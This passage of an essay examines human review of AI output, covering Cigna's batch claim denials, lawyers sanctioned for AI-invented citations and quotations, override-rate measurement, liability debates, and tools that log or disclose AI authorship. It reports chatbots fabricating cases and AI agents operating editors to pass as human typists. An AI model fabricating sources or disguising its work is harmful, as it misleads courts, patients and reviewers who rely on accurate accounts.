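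The commercial motive is a reason to check Anthropic's account, but it does not show that anyone misdescribed the work. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarizes a complaint in MIT Technology Review that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes. People can also give AI too much credit without any motive, as some participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study did after a chatbot put their ideas into words.

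The original prompt would be better evidence than anyone's description of it. If the scientists told the agents to look for repeats beside this type of enzyme, they supplied much of the idea. If they asked only for anything unusual in a DNA database, the agents did far more to decide what was worth noticing.

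## Records of human review in working systems and court cases

Workplace systems and court cases both provide evidence from people doing their ordinary jobs. Many workplace systems record how long a reviewer spent on a case and whether she changed the software's answer. When a lawyer cites a case that nobody can find, the judge can ask how it got into the filing and then check the lawyer's answer.

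### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. The health insurer Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, one of the doctors who review claims for the company, signed the denial letter. ProPublica, which investigated with The Capitol Forum, found in internal records that this doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

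PxDx, the system behind the denial, is much simpler than today's AI. It checks each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers a test or treatment acceptable, and flags mismatches. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

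That adds up to about 100 hours for 300,000 denials. The doctors may have reviewed some claims more carefully than the average suggests, but they could have spent a full minute on at most one in 50, even if they spent no time on the rest.

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. A later ProPublica article, reposted by PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for national health insurance, reported the times Cigna expected for other kinds of review. Cigna allowed four minutes for a prior authorization, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to cover expensive care. Some medical directors complained that this was too short to do a good job. At four minutes each, 121,000 claims would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

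These figures make it extremely unlikely that anyone reviewed each patient's records, but they are weaker evidence about whether the denials were right. A doctor could study the list once, agree that a test is pointless for certain diagnoses, and apply that conclusion to thousands of claims. She would have used medical judgment to approve the rule without using it to assess any particular patient's case.

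Cigna said it was "incorrect" that doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that its denials are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". The records contradict what the doctors' signatures implied, but the doctors ProPublica named did not respond, so there is no account from them to check. If the former employees are right, the doctors knew they had not opened the files, so poor memory or limited self-knowledge would not explain the discrepancy.

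When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so a small number of successful appeals would not show that most denials were correct.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse the company of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna (2025) denies in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm". According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge accepted Cigna's argument that three of the plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx because they had not shown that it was used to deny their claims.

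The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that the parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had begun to question its witnesses. The court had scheduled a trial for November 2027, so it had not yet decided whether the reviews were adequate.

### What an override rate can show

The published Cigna figures measure speed. Another common measure is the override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects the software's answer. A low rate can result from rubber-stamping or from careful review of software that is nearly always right.

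Suppose an employment office uses software to decide how much help each job seeker should get. In two different towns, officials review 1,000 recommendations and override ten, all of them wrong:

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations that officials corrected | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions that remained | 0 | 190 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |

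The officials in Town A caught every mistake, while those in Town B caught one in 20. Telling the towns apart requires knowing how often the software is wrong. To find out, an expert could decide 100 randomly chosen cases in each town without seeing the software's recommendations. If her judgments are reliable, they should differ from the recommendations in about one case in Town A and about 20 in Town B.

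The error rate also limits the share of errors that officials can have corrected, which is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If they overrode 1% of recommendations and the software was wrong 4% of the time, they corrected at most a quarter of its errors. They may have corrected fewer, because some overrides may have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. An auditor therefore also has to check whether the overrides were correct.

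The proportion of AI-drafted messages that a clinic's doctors send to patients unedited is also weak evidence of how well they checked them, because a good draft needs no editing. A message sent with a dangerous error is much better evidence that the doctor's check was inadequate, though it doesn't show whether she skipped the check or missed the error.

A programmer's overall approval rate for a coding agent's requests can mislead because the stakes vary so much. If she approves 98 of 100 requests, she may have correctly judged that those 98 were harmless, such as requests to run a test. It matters more whether she refused the request to delete the customer database. An override count also omits partial changes, such as those made by the physicians who used an AI's treatment plan as a starting point and improved on it.

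Even a realistic record may not show that a human did the review. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. A contractor could wait three minutes before submitting the AI's grades, and the log would show a plausible review time and rate of disagreement.

### Lawyers who explained their false citations

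The best-known court case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) recounts that a brief in a New York federal court cited seven cases that did not exist. For one of them, the AI had listed a real judge among those who supposedly decided it. The lawyers said that ChatGPT had tricked them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the judge sanctioned two lawyers and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Rule 11 requires a lawyer's legal arguments to rest on existing law.

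The lawyers' explanation may have been sincere, but it did not help them, because a lawyer who looks up a case and reads it cannot be fooled about whether it is real.

By 2026 the danger was widely known, so lawyers could no longer claim they didn't know about it. Some described how they had checked their work, and judges investigated these accounts.

#### Three rounds of AI checking

In February 2026, Judge Failla ruled in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* on the conduct of Steven Feldman, a lawyer in a New York trademark dispute. By his own count, 14 of the 60 cases in his brief did not exist. Feldman said under oath that he had found cases through Google and a research tool with AI features, then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He suggested that a citation checker had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections. When the judge said Feldman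 had not fully checked the citations himself, he agreed.

Judge Failla accepted that AI had invented the cases but did not accept that a checking tool had introduced them, because Feldman's explanations were inconsistent. Feldman may not have known which tool produced a particular citation after several had processed the text. Copies saved before and after each round could have shown where it came from. But he did know that he had not checked the cases himself, whichever tool had produced them.

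Poor memory is less likely to explain some of his other statements. He falsely told another lawyer that he had already notified the court of the errors. When a later filing also cited a nonexistent case, he sent the judge a screenshot of a search result as proof that the citation was real. The result had a similar name but a different citation, and concerned an unrelated area of law.

The judge also doubted his claim to have written his apology to the court. It mentioned "the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal", an Assyrian king, and contained far fewer grammatical errors than his other filings. He said that he had written every word apart from quotations and paraphrases, and had used AI only to review the content. Style is weaker evidence than a citation to a nonexistent case, since people may write more carefully when they are in trouble. But the apology also contained a quotation attributed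 to the *Mata* ruling that came from a law firm's article about it.

Judge Failla entered judgment against Feldman's client without a trial. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) quotes her as writing that Feldman gave many answers, "only a few of which were true".

#### Sources that did not contain the quotations

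Later that month, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had dropped its proposed AI certificate in 2024, considered a brief signed by the lawyer Heather Hersh. The judges listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in it. Most of the quotations were attributed to real cases, so checking only that each case existed would have missed them.

Hersh first said that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", and did not mention AI. When the judges asked directly, she said she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs.

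The judges then checked the six sources she had named. Google Scholar has no case summaries that could have misled her. Three other sites have summaries, but none contained the false quotations. The remaining two sources were generative AI products. Two of her misstatements were about the case she was arguing, including whether the other side had ever served a particular motion. She did not explain how public sources could have caused those errors.

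The court concluded that AI had written much, if not all, of the brief and that Hersh had checked none of it. The extent of AI's use is an inference, because the false quotations show that AI probably wrote those passages but not how much of the rest it wrote. The court concluded that Hersh had checked nothing partly because she described no steps to verify the brief, even when asked.

However, the judges had no reason to doubt that she learned of the errors only when the court pointed them out. She had probably not set out to deceive the court with the quotations, but the court thought she had misled it afterwards about where they came from. It fined her $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

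#### Five signatures on the same filings

Several people can sign the same document after doing very different things. In U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the judge asked each of the five lawyers on two filings with AI-generated errors to explain their part:

| Lawyer | Role in the two filings, by the lawyers' accounts |
|---|---|
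| Sandeep Seth | Wrote most of the text, used AI and did not verify the citations |
| Michael Doell | Drafted some sections of one filing |
| David Cooper, local counsel | Read both in full on the day they were due but checked no citations |
| Kenneth Kula | Worked on a different document |
| Christopher Joe, lead lawyer | Did not look at either before they reached the court |

These accounts are more believable than Feldman's because they are consistent with each other and most are against the speaker's interest. Joe, for example, gained little by admitting that he had never seen the filings.

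Cooper said that none of the quotations or citations had drawn his attention and that he had relied on the drafters for their accuracy. That is plausible, because false citations often look real. One gave a convincing case number for *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, a case that did not exist. The number belonged to a Social Security appeal that the same judge had handled. Cooper could truthfully have said "I read it", but his signature also certified that he had made a reasonable inquiry into the law.

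The judge found that all five had violated Rule 11. She released Doell from further sanctions and penalized the others according to their roles. She could do this only because she knew what each had done.

Other lawyers have made similar admissions. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania sanctioned a senior lawyer and the local colleague she had asked to sign a memorandum, after both admitted that they had not checked it. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), a lawyer admitted that he had not fully verified his citations and proposed a $1,000 fine for himself. People can evidently describe their own failure to check, though these lawyers did so only after the false citations had made that failure hard to deny.

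### A prosecutor's written reasons

An English case in October 2026 concerned a decision to continue prosecuting a child, rather than a lawyer's argument. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service referred three times in her recorded reasons for the decision to a 2024 case, *R v J*, that does not exist.

In a witness statement, the prosecutor said the citation was a mistake and she had meant a 2009 case with a similar name. The child's lawyers replied that the principles she claimed to have taken from *R v J* were not in the 2009 case either. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but did not determine where the citation came from. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) says that the Guardian understands it came from an AI answer to an internet search.

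If so, she may have read the answer among ordinary search results and never thought of herself as using AI. She might also have misremembered the source, since she compiled the record in April and didn't make her statement until October. The available evidence can't distinguish these possibilities from an attempt to cover up the error.

Bot Mutiny adds that the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days after she made it, but did not catch the nonexistent case. It came to light only after the child's lawyers received the written record.

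The judges let the prosecution continue because they found that the legal principles in the record were not wrong. They did not need to resolve how the error arose, and they left open how far an AI's answer had shaped the prosecutor's decision.

### What the case counts leave out

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions involving material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported a total of 2,334 cases as of November 23. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, which was a little over half finished.

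Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools for the decline and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. In February, by contrast, the Fifth Circuit had called the problem "worse—not better". The later counts support Charlotin's view, at least for errors that courts notice. But the Fifth Circuit also observed that the errors are now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to spot, so some of the decline could come from errors going undetected.

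Counts of British cases involving AI problems depend heavily on what people include. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, lists 100 UK incidents since early 2025, some of them only suspected or disputed. Lee warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly. About 64% of the entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves. Only 18% clearly involve lawyers acting for others, so the totals are a poor guide to how professionals behave.

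Charlotin says the *AI Hallucination Cases* database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. A case qualifies only if an AI invents something, the signer misses it, someone else notices it, and a judge discusses it. Lawyers who find the fake case before filing never appear, so the database can't show what share of lawyers check their work.

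Court cases can't show how often lawyers lie about checking AI output. A judge has little to investigate when a lawyer immediately admits a mistake, but may write a long ruling about one who gives evasive answers. The most detailed cases therefore probably make lawyers look less honest than they usually are.

AI's influence is even less likely to leave a trace that a court would notice. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes an exception. An English police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a victim's interview and asked for a statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The statement drew on what the victim had said, and a judge could not have exposed the AI's role by looking up a citation. But the officer's instructions to Copilot showed what the officer wanted it to do.

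AI can also influence a witness's testimony without any AI text being submitted to the court. *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a trial stopped after it emerged that the complainant had prepared with AI-generated documents. If nobody had discovered the documents, the court would have heard the complainant's testimony without knowing that AI had been used to prepare for it.

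Hicks counts arguments that "quietly hurt the client" among AI's legal mistakes. Suppose a lawyer follows a chatbot's advice to drop her client's best defense and rely on a weaker one. She finds ten real cases that support it, reads them all and signs the brief, and her certification under Rule 11 is true. If her client loses, the judge will see an ordinary argument that failed, and the case will not enter any database of AI errors.

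## Whether accountability depends on an accurate self-report

A lawyer can truthfully certify a brief and still lose the case because of a chatbot's bad advice, and a physician can follow a faulty AI without noticing. If a signature only establishes who is responsible for a mistake, it doesn't matter whether the signer accurately remembers or understands their own role. But if other people treat it as proof of a careful review, it misleads them when the signer is wrong about what happened. Some scholars object to holding the signer responsible, because this can put the blame on someone who had little control over the result.

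### Signatures that assign responsibility

Aviation law assigns responsibility without requiring pilots to report how much of the flying they did. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, quotes a US regulation that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of an aircraft. The regulation applies equally to a pilot who flies by hand and to one who monitors the autopilot.

Corrêa and colleagues say liability serves to compensate victims and to deter people from breaking the rules. On this view, liability can do both even if a doctor who signs an AI-drafted report doesn't know whose idea the diagnosis was. If the diagnosis is wrong, the patient has someone to sue, and a doctor who knows this has a reason to check the report before signing.

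Holding the signer responsible works even when the signer is forgetful or dishonest, which is an advantage over relying on self-reports. Judge Failla could hold Steven Feldman responsible for the invented cases in his brief without establishing which AI tool had produced them.

Britain applies the same idea to finance executives. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalize a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A bank executive in charge of AI-assisted lending will not have seen most of the loans, so they have no personal decisions about those loans to remember or explain. But the executive can decide which software to buy, how many people check its output and when to switch it off.

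In 2026 this approach gained ground among financial regulators, because firms now use AI for more decisions than people can approve one by one. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported in February that industry participants had told the Bank of England that traditional controls were under strain. In May, executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

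In June, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden discussed AI agents that trade and make payments in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at a European Central Bank forum. Euronext quotes her as saying that relying on a human in the loop for all of an agent's actions "is unlikely to be realistic". Nobody would have time to approve each payment from an agent that makes a thousand a minute. But Breeden also said that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", although the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. In their remarks, the regulators therefore favor responsibility for the whole process over approval of each output, but they don't show that current accountability rules can ensure it.

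It is also unclear what those rules require of a manager. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle argues that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability, and that recent findings on good practice from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, do little to clarify what it expects. A manager who can't tell which steps would count as reasonable has a weaker incentive to take the right ones. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) proposes enhanced regulatory checks for far fewer roles, though this would not necessarily reduce the number of people who answer for mistakes.

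### Signatures that serve as evidence

People often rely on a signature for more than knowing whom to sue. A California clinic can leave the AI notice off a message to a patient if a nurse has reviewed the message. A European lender can argue that a person, not software, refused a loan. In both cases the organization benefits from the claim of human review before any mistake comes to light. If the nurse did not read the message, the patient has lost a warning that a right to sue later doesn't replace, especially if the patient never learns that anything went wrong.

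The Wisconsin Supreme Court has upheld a criminal sentence by relying on a claim about how much an algorithm influenced the judge. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) discusses the case, *State v. Loomis* (2016). The sentencing judge had seen a score from COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The supreme court ruled that such scores may inform a sentence but not determine it. It let Loomis's sentence stand on the ground that the lower court "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score.

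Loomis was never sentenced without the risk score, so there was no other sentence to compare with the one he received. The judge's willingness to take responsibility would not have settled the matter either, because the complaint was that the score had improperly affected the outcome. Green also finds the reasoning circular, because risk scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use them if they may not change any.

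Defenders of the allocation view can reply that lawmakers should stop attaching benefits to claims that nobody can verify. California could require the AI notice on every AI-drafted message, reviewed or not, and Europe could give everyone scored by software the same right to challenge the result. This would remove the need for an accurate report, but patients would no longer be able to tell a message that a nurse had checked from one that nobody had read, and clinics would lose a reason to have nurses check.

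The evidence view can also be overstated. Signers usually know whether they opened a file and can often remember which sentences they wrote. These reports are imperfect, but courts routinely use imperfect evidence. The objection is much stronger against claims about influence, or about whose idea something was when a person and an AI worked together.

A true statement that a person reviewed a decision may be weak evidence that the decision was right. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes software that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of benefit fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't monitor, and if they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. When a person had reviewed the case, 44% were still wrong. The reviewed cases may have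 differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much the reviewers helped. The state settled a class action by promising to involve a person in every determination.

### Blame without control

Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the people who designed and bought it.

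One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators made the accident worse, but others had designed the control room, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the failure.

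Blaming the operator can also leave the fault in place. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues recount that the destroyer's new navigation system had let two helmsmen transfer steering control without realizing it, and that the notice showing who was steering was too small for them to spot. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

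Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they expect people to do things that most research suggests they can't do reliably, such as judging when to override a prediction. Green argues that these policies reassure the public that a flawed system is safe and give its owners someone to blame. For example, Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation.

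Green accepts that the detective could have investigated more thoroughly, so the criticism doesn't excuse every operator. Crootof and colleagues think a person may fairly be held responsible if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. An inspector can largely check this by looking at the reviewer's authority, the information on her screen, her training and her workload, without asking her what influenced her judgment.

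They also want lawmakers to say what the person is there to do. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, slowing the system down, preserving a job and taking the blame. A "stand-in" is there to show that something has been done about the risks of automation, whether or not the person does any useful work. They suspect that many people in the loop are now stand-ins. If a rule doesn't say whether a reviewer is there to catch errors or to give the applicant a human contact, nobody can judge whether "I performed my review" is true.

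The usual reply to these critics is that removing the named person may leave nobody accountable. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since society can't do the same with machines in the same way. *Humans Outside the Loop* shows why a lack of accountability is a practical worry in US law. Contracts often limit the liability of companies that make AI products, and existing negligence and product liability rules make it harder for an injured person to recover anything from them. The article therefore proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. If lawmakers removed the operator's liability before changing the other rules, victims could be worse off.

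Before an agency's leaders could use an algorithm, Green would require them to justify it in writing, produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and win approval in a public review. This would stop some bad systems before they harmed anyone. But approved systems will still make mistakes, and someone has to be held accountable for them.

### One wrongly denied claim

Suppose a patient asks her health insurer to pay for a heart scan. The insurer's software recommends denial because it finds no record of chest pain, although her family doctor described the pain in a letter two years ago. One of the insurer's physicians signs the denial, which says that she reviewed the records and reached her own decision. The patient appeals, an outside reviewer finds the letter, and everyone agrees that the denial was wrong.

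The physician might have signed without opening the file, as former employees said Cigna's doctors did. She might have read the file for ten minutes but skipped the letter because she had already read in the software's summary that there were no symptoms. Or she might have read everything on her screen carefully, but a fault kept the letter from appearing there.

| What the physician did | Allocation view | Evidence view | Crumple-zone critique |
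|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened the file | She answers for the denial | Her statement is false, and a log could show it | She shares the blame with whoever set her workload |
| Read the file but missed the letter | She answers for the denial | She did review it, but her claim to have decided independently is unreliable | The insurer answers for putting the summary first |
| Could not see the letter | She answers under a strict rule, but not if reasonable steps are enough | Her statement is true but doesn't show that the denial was right | The insurer or the software company answers |

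The views come closest to agreeing about the physician who never opened the file. She knew her statement was false when she signed it. A quota of ten seconds per claim would also implicate her managers, but her statement would still be false.

The invisible letter resembles a real case that Elish uses as a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had not delivered the dose. The operators could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. A strict version of the allocation view would still make the physician answer for the denial, just as a shop may have to refund a faulty kettle it did not make. That can be a sensible way to compensate the patient, but it is a poor reason to discipline the physician.

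The views differ most when she read the file and missed the letter. Under the allocation view, the denial was her decision and she should answer for it, whatever drew her attention away. Under the evidence view, the insurer can't use her signature to show that it complied with California's law, which forbids software from supplanting a provider's decision-making. The insurer may have broken that law even though she described her decision as honestly as she could. Critics fear that the insurer will discipline her but keep the summary at the top of the screen, in which case her replacement may miss the next letter for the same reason.

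The insurer can pay for the scan in every version, so the patient can be compensated without a named physician as long as the insurer itself is liable. The physician's personal liability mainly adds a motive for her to check.

### Whether liability makes people check

That motive can influence a physician who is deciding whether to open the file, but it may not influence one who believes she has already checked properly.

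Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 denials the software recommends are wrong. If the physician reads quickly, she catches eight of them and lets 32 through. If she reads thoroughly, she catches 32. Suppose also that 5% of patients appeal, and that appeals always expose a wrong denial. If she reads quickly, she will learn of only one or two of her 32 mistakes. Because so few of her denials are overturned, she may reasonably conclude that quick reading works.

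Suppose she must also pay a personal penalty of $10,000 for each wrong denial that comes to light. Thorough reading would prevent another 24 wrong denials per 1,000 claims. Appeals would have exposed 5% of those, or 1.2, so thorough reading would save her $12,000, or $12 per claim. But if she thinks a quick reading already catches 30 of the 40 errors, she expects thorough reading to catch only two more, so she expects to save only $1 per claim. The penalty would have to be 12 times as large to give her the same incentive. She might then find it easier to approve every claim, which would protect her from blame without improving her reading.

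Liability can make a physician less willing to disagree with the software. Green mentions a child welfare agency that required staff to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Such a rule may prevent careless overrides, but it makes agreeing with the software the easier choice. A physician may also expect her employer to be more forgiving of a mistake that its own software recommended than of one she made by overruling it.

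The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, shows that a strong motive to act correctly may not help people who misread their situation. Elish describes how ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, one of whom pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, as if lowering the nose had caused the stall.

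No legal penalty could have given the pilots a stronger reason to get it right. Better sensors might have prevented the emergency. Airbus had already begun replacing the type on this plane because of icing, but had not yet reached this plane, and making the pilots more accountable would not have sped that up. A physician working through a morning of insurance claims has more time than pilots in a four-minute emergency. If she is worried, she can slow down, but this helps only if she then checks the right things.

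Research gives some support to both sides. Jauhiainen (2025), in *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, a bachelor's thesis that reviews earlier studies, concludes that accountability improves people's performance and makes them gather and process more information. Accountability might therefore lead the physician to open a file that would otherwise stay unopened. Green, however, cites findings that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. An instruction to verify differs from a threat of liability, though, and participants in most of the experiments on AI's influence had little to lose. The research suggests that wanting to check well is not enough, but it doesn't show whether a serious personal penalty would have led the physician to find the letter.

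An insurer is better placed than its physician to discover that quick readings miss most errors, because it can compare thousands of decisions. If its senior managers are liable, they have a reason to find this out, and they can change the screen or the workload. The allocation view is therefore most convincing when it places responsibility at this level, where Green also wants it.

But a manager who must show they took reasonable steps needs evidence. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the FCA does not intend to write AI-specific rules, and advises firms to be able to show how their AI governance works in practice. If a manager's evidence is 10,000 signed statements that a physician "reached her own decision", accountability still depends on reports that the physicians may be unable to make accurately. A manager who has measured how many wrong denials the physicians fail to catch has evidence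 that doesn't depend on those reports.

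## Ways to record and test human involvement

An organization can get evidence about a person's part in AI-assisted work without relying on her memory, either by keeping records while she works or by testing how often she catches errors. No method provides evidence for every claim she might make about her role, and some methods change how she works.

### Records of prompts and edits

Writing software can record which sentences came from a chatbot, so the writer doesn't have to remember. *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023) describes a text editor with OpenAI's GPT-4 built in. The editor saves every prompt and answer, and sorts the prompts into requests for new text and requests for edits. When the writer pastes in part of an answer, the editor highlights it as AI-written and links it to the prompt. If she rewrites a phrase, the editor removes the highlight from that phrase and counts it as hers.

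Text counts as the writer's own even if she has only reworded the AI's idea. People in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment misattributed this kind of work most often. HaLLMark's designers tried to detect such influence automatically but found the methods unreliable, so they let writers mark passages as "AI-influenced" themselves. The tool therefore records wording but relies on the writer's judgment about ideas.

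Thirteen creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another with a plain editor and chatbot. On average, text taken directly from the AI made up 3.5% of the stories written with HaLLMark and 13.7% of the others, although the writers sent about as many prompts in both cases. Seeing the record apparently led them to copy less of the AI's text. But one writer said the highlighting "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine", so part of the drop may come from rewording the AI's text rather than using fewer of its ideas.

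Writers can also remove HaLLMark's labels. This suits those who want to disclose their AI use accurately, but it makes the record weak evidence against a dishonest writer. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter tool for teachers, conference organizers and others who judge someone else's writing. The tool logs typing, pasting, AI help and each time the writer leaves the workspace. It then issues a certificate with a replay of the session and a digital signature that exposes later changes to the certificate's main fields.

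Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a writer can still retype AI text from her phone. She can also have an AI agent operate the editor, so the researchers built a detector for automated typing. It caught 17 of 20 agent sessions and wrongly flagged none of 17 human sessions. With so few human sessions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 16%.

Other tools keep narrower records. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) lists Grammarly Authorship, which separates typed, pasted and AI-assisted text, and InkSync, which tracks generated content so that someone can check its facts later. The text editor in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) logs which AI suggestions a writer accepts, and the researchers compare this log with how much she feels the text is her own.

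A log of accepted suggestions can overstate the AI's share, because people may delete them later. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) found that 93% of the characters an AI inserted into stories and essays survived to the end. Only 14% of the code suggestions that programmers accepted stayed intact. A record of authorship therefore has to track changes to the text up to its final version.

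Davalos and Zhang also tested whether timing alone reveals AI use. They compared real sessions with simulated ones in which someone pastes in almost the whole text and then edits it lightly. Their software mistook real sessions for simulated ones in at most 0.5% of cases, but it had trouble telling ordinary AI help from work with little or no AI.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.5% matters when few people cheat. If 10 of 1,000 students copied a whole assignment and the software caught them all, it would also flag about five of the other 990, so about a third of the flagged students would be innocent. Those students might have dictated their work or drafted it in another program. Davalos and Zhang therefore say that a flag may be a reason to talk with the student but cannot support a finding of misconduct.

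These records are most useful for checking claims about who wrote the words. They can also contradict some claims about review. If a lawyer says she spent the afternoon revising a chatbot's draft, a log showing that she pasted it into the document four minutes before the deadline is strong evidence against her claim. The records provide little evidence about influence, because an AI can change what a writer thinks before she types anything.

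### Structured disclosure forms

Forms take much less work than logs. Ahmetoglu and colleagues designed one called DAISY for academic authors. They reviewed the policies of 11 publishers, found two disclosures in 100 recent papers, and held design sessions with 11 academics. One professor said it would never occur to her to declare AI help with language, then remembered that she had used AI to write titles.

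Authors use the DAISY form to report how much AI contributed to six activities: brainstorming, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. They choose none, low, medium or high for each and can add details. Other fields cover the tools and their versions, what the authors gave the tools, and how a person reviewed the results. DAISY turns the answers into a statement that the authors can edit. Filling in the form takes roughly five to ten minutes.

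In the trial, 31 academics each chose a paper they had worked on and wrote a disclosure for it, first without help and then with DAISY. Ahmetoglu and colleagues checked each disclosure for six items that publishers ask for. The average rose from 1.9 items without help to 4.4 in the text DAISY generated, and was 4.2 after the academics edited that text.

| Item | Without DAISY | With DAISY, before editing |
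|---|---|---|
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% |
| Version | 19% | 42% |
| Where in the paper AI was used | 16% | 81% |
| Purpose | 77% | 84% |
| Extent | 13% | 74% |
| Author's responsibility | 16% | 81% |

Some improvement was almost certain, because the form's questions cover the same items that the score counts. Everyone also used DAISY second, after already thinking about the question once. But the form added more than standard phrases. One author first disclosed only grammar edits. With DAISY, that author also disclosed that AI had drafted or rewritten some text and generated or revised several figures or tables, and named a different version of ChatGPT.

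This author probably remembered the figures but didn't realize that a disclosure should mention them. A form can solve that problem. It can't help someone who sincerely believes that the AI's idea was her own, because she will choose "none" for brainstorming. It also gives someone who wants to hide her AI use an easy way to do so. Nobody compared the statements in this trial with logs, so the results show that the statements became more complete, but not whether they became more accurate.

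### Estimating a person's contribution

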